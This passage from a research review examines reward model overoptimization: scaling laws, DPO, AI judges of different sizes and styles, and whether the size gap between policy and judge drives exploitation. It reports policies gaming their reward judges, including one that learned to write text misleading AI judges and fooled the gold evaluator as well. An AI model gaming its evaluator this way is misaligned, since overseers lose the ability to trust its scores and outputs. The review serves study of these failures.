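The 2022 laws give the effect of distance for a particular reward model but have no formula for the effect of its training data. When they announced their results, Gao and colleagues said that they suspected deeper theoretical reasons behind the formulas. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive the rising part of the curve from a simple model and add the missing variable. In their law, the best improvement that a developer can get from M comparisons and a KL budget of K grows as

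√min(log M, K).

In the model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of m such draws is about σ√(2 log m) above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so no method of using them can do better than picking the best of those 2M, a limit that grows as √log M. The KL budget K sets a separate limit of σ√(2K), regardless of the data, and the lower of the two limits applies.

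Both limits rise slowly. Increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √log M from 3.21 to 3.55, or about 11%. If K is already above log M, moving the policy further gains nothing.

This law doesn't include the size of the reward model or the policy. Its upper limit holds however the developer turns the comparisons into scores, so a larger reward model can bring the policy closer to the limit but can't raise it. True reward also never falls under this law. To show that a policy can reach the predicted rate of growth, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected true reward given all the comparisons. Optimizing against such a proxy does no harm on average. Overoptimization occurs because a real reward model falls short of this ideal, and the model's size could affect how far short it falls.

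To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70B reward model as the gold evaluator and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The policy was a 4B model, so the proxies were 0.15, 0.43 and 1 times its size. Without training the policy, they sampled 8,192 answers from it for each of 128 new prompts. They then used the proxies to select among the answers, either by best-of-n or by a reweighting that approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score at any n.

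For best-of-n, the proposed law, a + b√(log M), explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks for the 0.6B proxies, 98.9% for the 1.7B proxies and 97.2% for the 4B proxies. For the 0.6B proxies, a curve in √M explained only 80.3%, while a curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to the proposed law to tell the two apart. The proposed law fitted significantly better for the larger proxies. It also still fitted fairly well when the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels.

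The law has the same form at all three sizes, but a and b can differ between sizes, so it could fit well at every size whether the 4B proxy's advantage is large or small. The finding is about how returns to data diminish, and it doesn't replace the earlier result that β falls with size.

The law is also hard to use to decide when to stop optimizing, because it leaves out constants. Best-of-n with 8,192 samples uses about 8.0 nats, which is less than log M for any dataset of more than about 3,000 comparisons. Taken literally, the short formula implies that data beyond that size should not have helped, yet the peaks kept rising up to 300,000 comparisons. The full theory allows for this because it includes only the comparisons relevant to a given prompt. A developer would need to know how many there are to set K.

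### When the policy is its own reward model

Some training methods have no separate reward model. The best known is *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. It relies on a result about reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength τ. The ideal policy in that case gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), where π₀ is the starting policy and r the reward. Solving for the reward gives

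r(y) = τ log[π(y)/π₀(y)] + a constant,

and the constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one compares two answers. Any policy therefore implies a reward, which is high for answers that have become more likely since the start. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict people's choices. For example, take τ = 0.5 and a policy that has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other. The implied rewards differ by 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, which predicts that people choose the first answer about 67% of the time.

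The evaluator and the policy are then one network, so the size ratio is always 1. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which use the same implied reward but penalize errors differently. They trained models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, with seven penalty strengths for each. They then used GPT-4 to measure how often the resulting summaries beat those in the dataset.

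Quality again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. At the same settings, the 1B model moved much further than the larger ones, performed worse and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO. Smaller models also relied more on length, which explained more of the variation in their implied rewards.

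The 2022 reinforcement-learning law fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. The experiment therefore supports a hump-shaped curve in d but gives no reason to prefer either formula.

DPO never scores new answers, so the policy can't find ones that the evaluator overrates during training, and the reason it still overoptimizes is less obvious. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the comparisons don't cover most possible answers, and the training objective often doesn't constrain them either. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The objective is at its best whenever training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that splits its probability evenly between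 A and B satisfies this, but so does one that puts all its probability on C, which nobody has judged. In language there are vastly more unjudged answers, and training can shift probability onto them.

Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how well the implied reward predicted preferences and how good the policy's summaries were. This seems to conflict with the idea that equal loss means equal robustness, at least for methods in which one network is both the reward model and the policy.

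In these runs, overoptimization changed a lot with size while the ratio stayed at 1, so the ratio can't be the only thing that matters. But the larger models also wrote better from the start, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the benefit of a better implied reward.

### Absolute size and relative size

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reviews how alignment problems change with scale. It cites the 2022 experiment as evidence that larger proxies lead to higher gold scores, and the work on direct methods as evidence that a 6.9B model overoptimizes less than a 1B one. Neither result shows how large an evaluator has to be for a given policy. The policy always had 1.2 billion parameters in the main 2022 runs, so any curve that fits β against the proxy's size fits it equally well against the ratio of proxy size to policy size.

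The two readings lead to very different predictions for a larger policy. Suppose a 3B reward model, the largest proxy in the experiment, is used to train a 120B policy. If β depends on the reward model's own size, the reward model should be about as robust as it was with the 1.2B policy. If β depends on the ratio of the two sizes, it should do no better than a 30M proxy did with the 1.2B policy in 2022, because each is a fortieth of its policy's size. Telling these apart requires varying the policy's size as well, which Gao and colleagues did only briefly, with two policies.

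## AI judges: what size and written reasoning change

Raychev and colleagues used AI judges as evaluators and varied the sizes of both the policy and the judge. They also compared judges that reason in writing with judges that answer at once, to test whether using more computation on each judgement gives a safer reward.

### Training story writers against a judge

The task was creative writing, where no program can check an answer, and all the models came from the Qwen3 family. The gold evaluator was a 32B model that the team fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. The stories in each pair answered the same prompt, and the one with more votes counted as better. On 1,000 other pairs, the model picked the story with more votes 79% of the time. It answered without reasoning, which kept evaluation costs manageable.

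The gold evaluator then labelled about 21,800 pairs, and the team trained judges of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters to predict its labels. The *answer-only* judges learned to output the label directly. The *reasoning* judges learned by GRPO, writing eight judgements of each pair, and training made those with the right verdict more likely, regardless of the reasoning.

These judges trained policies of 0.6B to 8B by *online DPO*. Ordinary DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while the online version makes new ones at every step:

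1. The current policy writes two stories for each of 192 prompts.
2. The judge compares the two stories twice, in both orders. If the verdicts contradict each other, the trainer drops the pair.
3. The DPO update makes the preferred story more likely relative to the other.
4. The updated policy writes the next stories.

A run of 460 steps needs about 177,000 verdicts. Every ten steps, the gold evaluator judged the policy's current stories, and the team turned its verdicts into Elo ratings. If one policy leads another by 100 points, the gold evaluator should prefer its story about 64% of the time. Only differences between ratings matter, because the zero point is arbitrary.

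### Larger judges and larger policies

For a 4B policy trained with answer-only judges, a judge 3.5 times the policy's size was clearly better than one of equal size. The policy's peak rating was 1488 with a 4B judge, 1549 with an 8B judge and 1719 with a 14B judge. The 231-point gap between the 4B and 14B results means that the policy trained with the 14B judge would win about 79% of comparisons against the one trained with the 4B judge.

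Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less regularly. The 4B policy peaked at 1507 when trained with the 8B judge, but at only 1451 with the 14B judge. Larger judges also did better in other studies. *RewardDance* (2025) reports less reward hacking with larger generative reward models for images and video, from 1B to 26B, and Wang found that the larger judge within a model family was fooled less severely.

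Raychev and colleagues summarized their 16 main runs with a formula in which each doubling of a model's size adds a fixed number of points to the average of a run's five best ratings. With answer-only judges, doubling the judge's size added 136 points and doubling the policy's size added 176. With reasoning judges, the gains were 116 points for the judge and 119 for the policy. The formula has six constants fitted to only 16 runs, so it describes these runs but can't reliably predict others.

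The effect of policy size depended on the kind of judge. With a 4B answer-only judge, larger policies reached higher ratings, and the 8B policy peaked at 1736 at step 450, almost at the end of its run. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy still had the highest peak of the four policies, but it peaked near step 130 and then declined. The 4B policy peaked near step 320, and the two smaller policies peaked near the end of their runs.

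The judge's size can't explain these different peaks, because the judge was the same in all four runs. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Or they may change more per step, and so pass the same peak earlier without being better at exploiting the judge. The answer-only runs show that a large policy need not go wrong early, even when its judge has half as many parameters. But there was only one run for each combination.

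A developer might expect to handle an early peak by stopping early, but the training judge gives no sign of when to stop. In the run with a 4B policy and a 4B reasoning judge, the judge's own rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460. Over the same steps, the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The team fitted these two scales separately, and neither is comparable with the peaks above.)

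The best way to divide parameters between the policy and the judge also depended on the kind of judge. An 8B policy with a 4B judge and a 4B policy with an 8B judge both total 12B parameters. With answer-only judges, the pairing with the larger policy did better, averaging 1645 over its five best ratings against 1513 for the other pairing. With reasoning judges, the pairing with the larger judge did better, by 1488 to 1402.

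### More accurate judges, worse policies

On pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator more often than the answer-only judges did at every size. Training raised the 4B reasoning judge's accuracy from 60.0% to 83.2%. But when the judges supplied the rewards, the answer-only judge led to a higher peak in seven of the eight matched settings.

| Policy | Judge | Size ratio | Answer-only lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
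|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | 6.7 | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 2.4 | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 0.15 | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 0.43 | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 1 | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 2 | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 3.5 | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 0.5 | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The intervals come from resampling the gold evaluator's comparisons. They exclude zero in five settings, but they don't cover variation between repeated training runs. Ratings can move a lot between snapshots. In one run with an untrained reasoning judge, the policy's rating rose from 414 to 542 in ten steps. A peak might therefore be partly luck, although averaging each run's five best ratings gives the same result in seven of eight settings. The policies trained with reasoning judges were less stable, losing an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of the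 run, compared with 60 for the others.

A judge's accuracy did not reliably predict how good a policy it would train, even among versions of the same judge. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 trained a better policy than the version from step 300, although it agreed with the gold evaluator less often (79.2% of the time, compared with 82.3%).

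### Accuracy on fixed data and usefulness as a reward

An accuracy test measures how often a judge is right about a fixed set of answers. During training, the policy's answers change in response to the judge's verdicts, so the kinds of mistakes the judge makes matter as well as their number.

Suppose twist endings always make a story worse, but a judge always prefers them and is right about everything else. If 5% of stories have a twist, about 9.5% of pairs contain exactly one story with a twist (2 × 0.05 × 0.95), so the judge is 90.5% accurate. Training a policy against this judge makes twists more common. Once half of the stories have one, half of the pairs contain exactly one, and the judge's accuracy has fallen to 50%. A judge with the same initial accuracy but random mistakes would still be right 90.5% of the time, and its mistakes wouldn't push the policy in any consistent direction.

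Raychev and colleagues make a related point about a single DPO update. Let Δ be the increase in the better story's log-probability since the start of training, minus the same quantity for the worse story. Reversing the verdict changes the gradient of the loss by β∇Δ, where β is the strength of the DPO penalty and ∇Δ points in the direction that the network's parameters would move to increase Δ. ∇Δ varies in direction and size from pair to pair, so two judges that make the same number of mistakes can train a policy very differently. The team didn't measure these gradients, so this explanation of the reversal is possible but unconfirmed.

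Even a judge that ranks every answer correctly can be a poor source of rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but in basic policy-gradient training the size of the update also depends on the gaps between them. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there. GRPO falls in between because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which cancels a uniform shrinking of the gaps.

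In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8B policy with each of two judges. One was an ordinary 14B Qwen3 model, and the other was RRM-32B, a 32B model trained specifically for judging. Their accuracy differed by at most 0.6 percentage points on each of three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the 32B judge collapsed on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions. Neither that judge's accuracy nor its size, four times that of the policy, predicted the collapse.

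### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The two judges did differ in the reasons they gave. Lai and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to compare the judges' reasons with reference explanations. On one benchmark, 59.0% of the 32B judge's correct verdicts came with reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 40.0% for the 14B judge. In one of their examples, a user describes a presentation that went terribly. One reply is better because it is kind, but the judge prefers it for its bullet points. An accuracy test counts that verdict as correct, but a policy trained against the judge can earn more reward by adding bullet points.

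Training a judge on verdicts alone can make its reasons worse. When Lai and colleagues trained the 14B judge this way, its accuracy on that benchmark rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline. After training, its judge found 21% of the reasons that human experts had given, down from 25%. It also praised one answer without comparing it with the other in 62% of its listed reasons, up from 18%. Verdict-only training rewards the effort of checking an answer for specific faults only if it changes the verdict, so the judge learned to rely on easier cues.

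More computation per judgement therefore doesn't necessarily make the reward safer. A judge can write a thousand tokens justifying a preference for bullet points, and if the verdict matches the label, training makes that text more likely. Raychev and colleagues found that taking the majority of 5 or 16 written judgements improved accuracy only modestly, so they used a single judgement for each order of the stories.

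Policies scored higher when their judges had been rewarded for their reasons as well as their verdicts. Wang and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct verdict by a score for matching the experts' reasons, and their judge then found 37% of those reasons. A policy trained with this judge scored 69.1 on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard v2 benchmark, compared with 62.0 for a policy trained with a judge rewarded only for its verdicts. Both policies were the same size as their judges. With Lai and colleagues' 14B judge, the policy averaged 61.7 over eight benchmarks when the judge had been rewarded for its reasons and 59.4 when it had been rewarded only for its verdicts.

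But mismatched reasons don't always produce a worse policy. The untrained 14B judge gave better reasons than the verdict-only judge, but its policy averaged slightly lower, at 59.1. Lai and colleagues report correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between a judge's accuracy and its policy's results. When they counted a verdict only if its reason also matched, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. They tested only a handful of judges, though, and the one whose policy collapsed could account for much of the correlation.

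### How much depends on the gold evaluator

Raychev and colleagues hypothesize that their reasoning judges trained worse policies because GRPO rewarded the judges only for their verdicts, which let their reasoning degrade. The experiment can't isolate the effect of written reasoning, because the answer-only judges were trained differently, by directly imitating the labels.

The gold evaluator may also have favoured the answer-only judges because it was also an answer-only Qwen3 model. Fine-tuned judges might revert to their original models' preferences on unfamiliar stories. If so, the answer-only judges and the gold evaluator could share preferences that human readers don't have, and a policy that scored well with the judge would also score well with the gold evaluator. The team suggested comparing the gold evaluator with its own original model on human stories and on stories from early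 and late in training, but had not done so.

A second judge gave the answer-only side little support. Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model, compared stories from the best-rated policies in two of the settings with a 4B policy, using 40 prompts for each. It preferred the answer-only side on 17 of 40 prompts in the setting with 4B judges and 25 of 40 in the setting with 14B judges. The total of 42 out of 80 doesn't establish that either side was better. If the second judge had agreed with the gold ratings, the answer-only side's leads of 135 and 269 points would have produced about 60 wins. Its large advantage in those settings therefore seems at least partly specific to the gold evaluator.

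A policy can also earn a high gold rating while writing repetitively. At its peak gold rating, the 4B policy trained with the 4B answer-only judge began 94% of its stories with the same line. The gold evaluator compared stories one pair at a time, so it couldn't penalize repetition across the whole set.

### Reasoning judges that learned from the gold evaluator's reasoning

A second large experiment found the opposite ranking. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a wide mix of user requests instead of stories. Their gold evaluator was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons in writing before scoring an answer from 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7B to 14B parameters on about 164,000 of its scores.

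The answer-only judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, of 1.7B, 4B and 8B, first learned to imitate the gold evaluator's written reasoning as well as its scores. They were then trained with GRPO, using a reward of 1 − e²/81, where e is the difference between the judge's score and the gold score, so an error of 3 points received 0.89. The GRPO stage mostly taught them to stop producing badly formatted verdicts.

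Liu and colleagues then trained three policies of 4B to 8B parameters with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. Training against answer-only judges ended in severe overoptimization at every judge size. The judges eventually gave most of the policies the maximum score of 9, while the gold scores fell. Larger judges generally delayed the decline and allowed a higher peak gold score, but even the 14B judge, which was larger than any of the policies, did not prevent the decline. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tested.

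With 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the policies' gold scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to produce these gains, and its policies' scores fell, though less than with an answer-only judge of the same size.

The judges' agreement with the gold evaluator on fixed data did not predict these outcomes. The table shows this agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 100 is perfect.

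| Judge | Agreement | Policies' gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, answer-only | 87.8 | Overoptimization |
| 14B, answer-only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Overoptimization |
| 8B, reasoning, GRPO only | 86.0 | Overoptimization |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |

The gold evaluator wrote a rubric for each request. These rubrics gave the 14B judge the highest agreement in the table but didn't stop the policy from exploiting that judge. The 8B judge trained with GRPO alone and the 4B judge that first imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning had almost the same agreement, but only the policies trained with the 4B judge kept improving by the gold evaluator's standard.

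Longer reasoning helped when the judge had learned it from the gold evaluator. Liu and colleagues trained three versions of the 8B judge on reasoning that averaged 43, 200 and 982 tokens. Judges trained on longer reasoning had higher agreement and produced better policies on average. In this experiment, a small judge that reasoned was a better use of compute than a large one that didn't. For an 8B policy and 1,200 tokens of prompt and answer, judging takes about 0.9 times the computation of writing the answer with the 4B judge and 982 tokens of reasoning, and 1.75 times with the 14B answer-only judge.

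But when the team read about 100 outputs of the 8B Llama policy it had trained with the 4B reasoning judge, it found that the policy had earned its high gold scores by learning to write text that misleads AI judges, not by giving better answers. The gold evaluator still missed these attempts, even though its instructions warned about them and the team rewrote those instructions several times. The same policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 was the judge, ahead of several much stronger models. The other two policies scored much lower.

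The gold scores therefore did not show a serious case of judge hacking. They can reveal overoptimization only if the policy hasn't also fooled the gold evaluator. The result also weakens other evidence from Arena-Hard v2, including the gain from 62.0 to 69.1 that Wang and colleagues report, although nothing suggests that their policies used such tricks.

Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 8B judges that chose between two answers, as Raychev and colleagues' judges did. The reasoning judge again led to high gold scores, while the answer-only judge again led to overoptimization. Scoring answers one at a time therefore doesn't seem to explain why the two studies' rankings differ. Comparing every pair among a prompt's eight answers made training about six times slower, which limited the team to a small test.

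### Reconciling the two experiments

Both studies found that a larger judge usually gives a higher peak, that training a judge for the task makes it more useful, and that accuracy on fixed data is a poor way to choose between kinds of judge. Their results on reasoning judges are also more alike than they first appear. The reasoning judges in Raychev and colleagues' main runs learned from verdicts alone, and this approach led to overoptimization in Liu and colleagues' study too.

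Raychev and colleagues couldn't have copied the gold evaluator's reasoning, because that evaluator didn't write any. They also trained a 4B judge on the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B model, but the judge reached only 64.7% accuracy, compared with 83.2% from GRPO, and they didn't use it in the main runs.

The studies' results differ more for answer-only judges, which held up fairly well over 460 steps in one study and failed in every run of up to 1,200 steps in the other. The shorter runs may have stopped before the decline, since the 8B policy was still near its best at step 450, and weakening the DPO penalty from 0.1 to 0.002, which lets the policy move further, raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1122 instead of causing a decline. But the studies also used different tasks and training algorithms, and a step doesn't represent the same amount of training in each.

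In both experiments, the gold evaluator gave the highest scores to policies trained with the judges that most resembled it. An answer-only gold evaluator favoured policies trained with answer-only judges, and one that reasoned favoured policies trained with judges that had copied its reasoning. Resemblance could help because the judge has learned the right standard more fully, or because it makes the same mistakes as the gold evaluator, as happened with the misleading text. To find out which, researchers could have both kinds of gold evaluator score every policy and have people read a sample of the outputs.

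## Whether the size ratio matters, or only the evaluator's own skill

Larger evaluators usually train better policies, and there are two possible explanations. According to the *gap account*, a policy exploits its evaluator more the further its ability exceeds the evaluator's. Wang attributes this view partly to Kenton and colleagues, who trained policies against a weaker judge. According to the *quality account*, exploitation depends on how many mistakes the evaluator makes and how easy they are to find, so a good evaluator stays good whatever policy it scores.

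The answer is important because developers keep training larger policies. If the size ratio matters, a reward model that worked for one policy may fail for the next, and developers have to enlarge both together. If only the reward model's own skill matters, they can keep the old one.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

Experiments that keep the policy fixed can't separate the two accounts, because the evaluator's size and the size ratio then change together. The same problem arises with measures of skill instead of size. An experiment has to vary both models:

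| Change | Exploitation on the gap account | Exploitation on the quality account |
|---|---|---|
| Larger evaluator, same policy | Falls | Falls |
| Larger policy, same evaluator | Rises | Stays the same |
| Both larger by the same factor | Stays the same | Falls |

In Rafailov and colleagues' DPO runs, larger models overoptimized less while the size ratio stayed at 1, which fits the explanation based on evaluator quality in the last row. But the same network was both policy and evaluator in those runs, so training a larger policy against an unchanged evaluator is a more direct test.

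### One reward model, two policies

Gao and colleagues ran this test on a small scale. They optimized policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same 12M reward model, expecting the larger policy to overoptimize substantially faster. Instead, the two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same difference between proxy and gold scores, which indicates how far a policy has exploited the proxy. The 6B policy had a higher gold score from the start and gained less from training. It also took more training steps to reach the same KL. Results were similar with a 3B reward model.

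These results are evidence against the idea that only the size ratio matters. The 12M reward model was 1/500 the size of the 6B policy, the same ratio as a 2.4M reward model with the 1.2B policy. The team's reward models below 3M did barely better than chance, so if only the ratio mattered, the 6B policy should have learned almost nothing useful from the 12M model. Instead, its gold score rose and fell much like the smaller policy's.

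The team's tentative explanation is that training with a KL penalty ideally produces a policy proportional to π₀(y)·exp(r(y)/τ), and the policy's size affects this formula only through the starting policy π₀. If the penalty coefficient τ is 1 and the reward model overrates one kind of answer by 2 points, training makes that kind of answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely as it should be relative to others, whether the policy has 1.2B or 6B parameters. A larger policy models the human demonstrations it learned from more accurately, but it doesn't exploit the reward model's errors more. Real training only approximates this ideal, and a policy that could work out how its evaluator behaves might not follow the formula.

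Gao and colleagues warn that they tried only two policy sizes and may have missed a trend. Wang seems to misread them as also reporting contrary internal findings on policy size. The note about contrary internal findings is attached to a different result, on how many comparisons reward models of different sizes need before they start to improve.

### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

Wang varied both the policy and the judge, using grade-school maths word problems from GSM8K. The two policies, with 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, solved 33% and 61% of 200 test problems before reinforcement learning. Wang trained them with GRPO against frozen judges from several model families, with two to four runs for each of 12 policy-judge pairs.

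To measure how far a policy fools its judge, Wang first sets an acceptance threshold for each pair so that the judge accepts 80% of the untrained policy's correct answers. Let F₀ be the share of wrong answers that pass this threshold before training, and F the share that pass it later. The *fooled fraction* is

h = (F − F₀)/(1 − F₀).

The measure h is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. For example, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 22% of the 1.5B policy's wrong answers before training and 54% late in training. That is a rise of 32 percentage points out of a possible 78, so h is 32/78, or 0.41.

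The table gives the average of h over steps 101 to 150, which Wang calls the *plateau*, and roughly how many steps passed before h first stayed above 0.3. It also gives the judge's skill before training, measured by how often the judge scores a random correct answer from that policy above a random wrong one.

| Policy | Judge | Size ratio | Judge's skill | Steps to h = 0.3 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
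| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 3.1 | 74.0% | 14 | 0.98 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 6.3 | 84.4% | 17 | 0.82 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 15.5 | 88.5% | 49 | 0.37 |
| 0.5B | Llama, 3B | 6.6 | 76.2% | 19 | 0.83 |
| 0.5B | Llama, 8B | 16.4 | 84.2% | 23 | 0.67 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 1B | 3.0 | 75.9% | 13 | 0.99 |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2, 7B | 14.9 | 82.9% | 17 | 0.85 |
| 1.5B | Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.39 | 70.2% | 18 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.0 | 67.7% | 17 | 0.97 |
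| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 2.0 | 80.8% | 23 | 0.65 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 4.9 | 87.3% | 45 | 0.41 |
| 1.5B | Llama, 3B | 2.1 | 69.7% | 34 | 0.80 |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less, but size was a poor guide across families. Three judges were 15 to 16 times the size of the 0.5B policy, but their plateaus were 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. The 7B OLMo-2 judge did slightly worse than a Qwen judge with fewer than half its parameters. Something other than the size ratio must account for these differences, and the order of the three plateaus matched the order of the judges' skill.

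Four of the judges scored both policies, which allows the same test as Gao and colleagues' experiment. If the size gap matters, the larger policy, at 1.5B, should have fooled each of these judges sooner and more thoroughly. With three of the judges, h levelled off at about the same value for both policies, and the 3B Qwen judge was fooled less by the larger policy. The main exception is that with the 7B judge, h reached 0.5 after about 90 steps for the larger policy and 192 for the smaller one. But 0.5 is just above where these runs levelled off, so small fluctuations determine when a run crosses it. The two policies took about equally long to reach 0.3.

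The larger policy's wrong answers might also have come from harder problems, where mistakes could be easier or harder to spot. To check this, Wang looked only at 324 problems that both policies had got wrong in every sample before training. The pattern was nearly the same. With the 3B Qwen judge, h reached 0.83 for the smaller policy and 0.66 for the larger. With the 7B judge, it reached 0.37 and 0.34.

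### Comparing the judge's skill with its lead

Wang also compared skill directly, defining the capability gap as the log-odds of the judge's skill minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. The log-odds of a probability x is log[x/(1 − x)]. For the 3B Qwen judge and the 0.5B policy, the gap is log(0.844/0.156) − log(0.33/0.67), or 2.40. Because the gap compares judging with solving, a value of zero doesn't mean that judge and policy are equally capable.

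Before running the 3B Qwen judge, Wang picked two comparisons in which the less skilled judge had the larger lead. In the clearer one, the 0.5B policy trained against the 3B judge and the 1.5B policy against the 7B judge. The 3B judge had the larger lead (2.40 against 1.49) and the larger size ratio. If the lead determined how quickly a policy fools its judge, fooling the 3B judge should have taken at least as long as fooling the 7B judge. Instead, h reached 0.5 after 26 steps with the 3B judge and 90 with the 7B judge. The policy trained against the 3B judge had also moved less than half as far in KL when h reached 0.3, and its plateau was twice as high.

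The other comparison was between the 0.5B policy with the 1.5B judge and the 1.5B policy with the 3B judge. The smaller judge again had the larger lead, 1.76 against 0.99, but it failed sooner, after 19 steps instead of 37.

These comparisons are evidence against the view that the gap in skill between judge and policy alone decides the outcome. The policy's ability may still have some effect. For example, if the judge's skill, measured in log-odds, mattered five times as much as the policy's, the more skilled judges could still have done better in both comparisons.

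Across all 12 pairs, the plateau had a rank correlation of −0.69 with the judge's skill and −0.30 with its lead. (At −1, a better judge would always have a lower plateau.) The 95% interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so it doesn't clearly exclude zero. The interval is also too narrow because it treats the 12 pairs as independent, although they share judges and policies.

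The 12 pairs settle little because the lead equals the judge's log-odds minus a constant for each policy. Within the seven pairs with the 0.5B policy, and within the five with the 1.5B policy, ranking the judges by skill therefore gives the same order as ranking them by lead. Only comparisons between the two policies can distinguish the two accounts, so adding judges alone would not help much. The experiment most needs more policies.

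Wang also tested how well skill predicts the plateau for three new judges. A formula fitted to eight earlier pairs predicted their plateaus with an average error of 0.095 and put them in the right order. A random guess would get that order right one time in six, so this is only mild support for the quality account.

### The one judge smaller than its policy

Only the 0.6B judge was smaller than its policy, and it is a weak test because it solved nearly as many problems as the 1.5B policy. Wang compared it with the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, which was slightly worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If the 0.6B judge had failed sooner despite its better skill, that would have been evidence for the gap account.

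That did not happen. With both judges, h reached 0.3 after 17 or 18 steps, and it took longer to reach 0.5 with the smaller judge (30 steps against 21). Both plateaus were close to the maximum, so they could show almost nothing about whether one judge failed more completely. The smaller judge also came from a different model generation and used a different prompt format.

Skill doesn't fully explain this judge's results either. The 3B Llama judge had almost the same skill score with the same policy, but h took nearly twice as long to reach 0.3 and plateaued at 0.80 instead of 0.98. Judges with similar scores before training can still make different kinds of mistakes.

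Wang had planned to use a 0.5B judge from the policy's own family, which would have separated the effect of size from that of family. It fell below Wang's 60% minimum for skill, so Wang never used it as a reward. The minimum excluded nearly useless judges, but also the kind of weak judge for which the gap account's prediction is strongest.

The study covers one task, with small policies and judges that answer in one word. It is a preprint by a single author, Wang, who designed the stages and checked the results. Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the code, ran the experiments, computed the statistics and wrote the manuscript. Written plans for each stage, fixed in advance, left less room to choose favourable analyses, but Wang added the capability-gap measure and the correlations across 12 pairs after seeing the data.

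### How the policy affects the judge's skill

The effects of the size ratio and the judge's own skill are hard to separate, because a judge's skill depends on which policy's answers it reads. All four judges that scored both the 0.5B and 1.5B policies were worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones when the answers came from the 1.5B policy. Before any training, the 3B Qwen judge accepted 27% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers and 36% of the 1.5B policy's.

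*Variation in Verification* (2025) had every verifier model check answers from every generator model. The verifiers accepted most correct answers, whichever model wrote them, but missed more of the mistakes in answers from stronger generators. The paper's explanation is that weaker models tend to contradict themselves, which is easy to notice, while stronger models more often make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it to a well-structured wrong answer.

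This supports a limited version of the gap account, in which a more capable policy starts out with mistakes that are harder to catch. It doesn't show that training exploits the evaluator faster, because *Variation in Verification* involved no training. Wang's fooled fraction leaves out the judge's initial disadvantage because it subtracts the judge's initial error rate. Even without that subtraction, the larger policy did not consistently get a higher share of its wrong answers accepted late in training. The 3B Qwen judge accepted 78% of the larger policy's wrong answers and 86% of the smaller policy's.

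### Oversight as a contest

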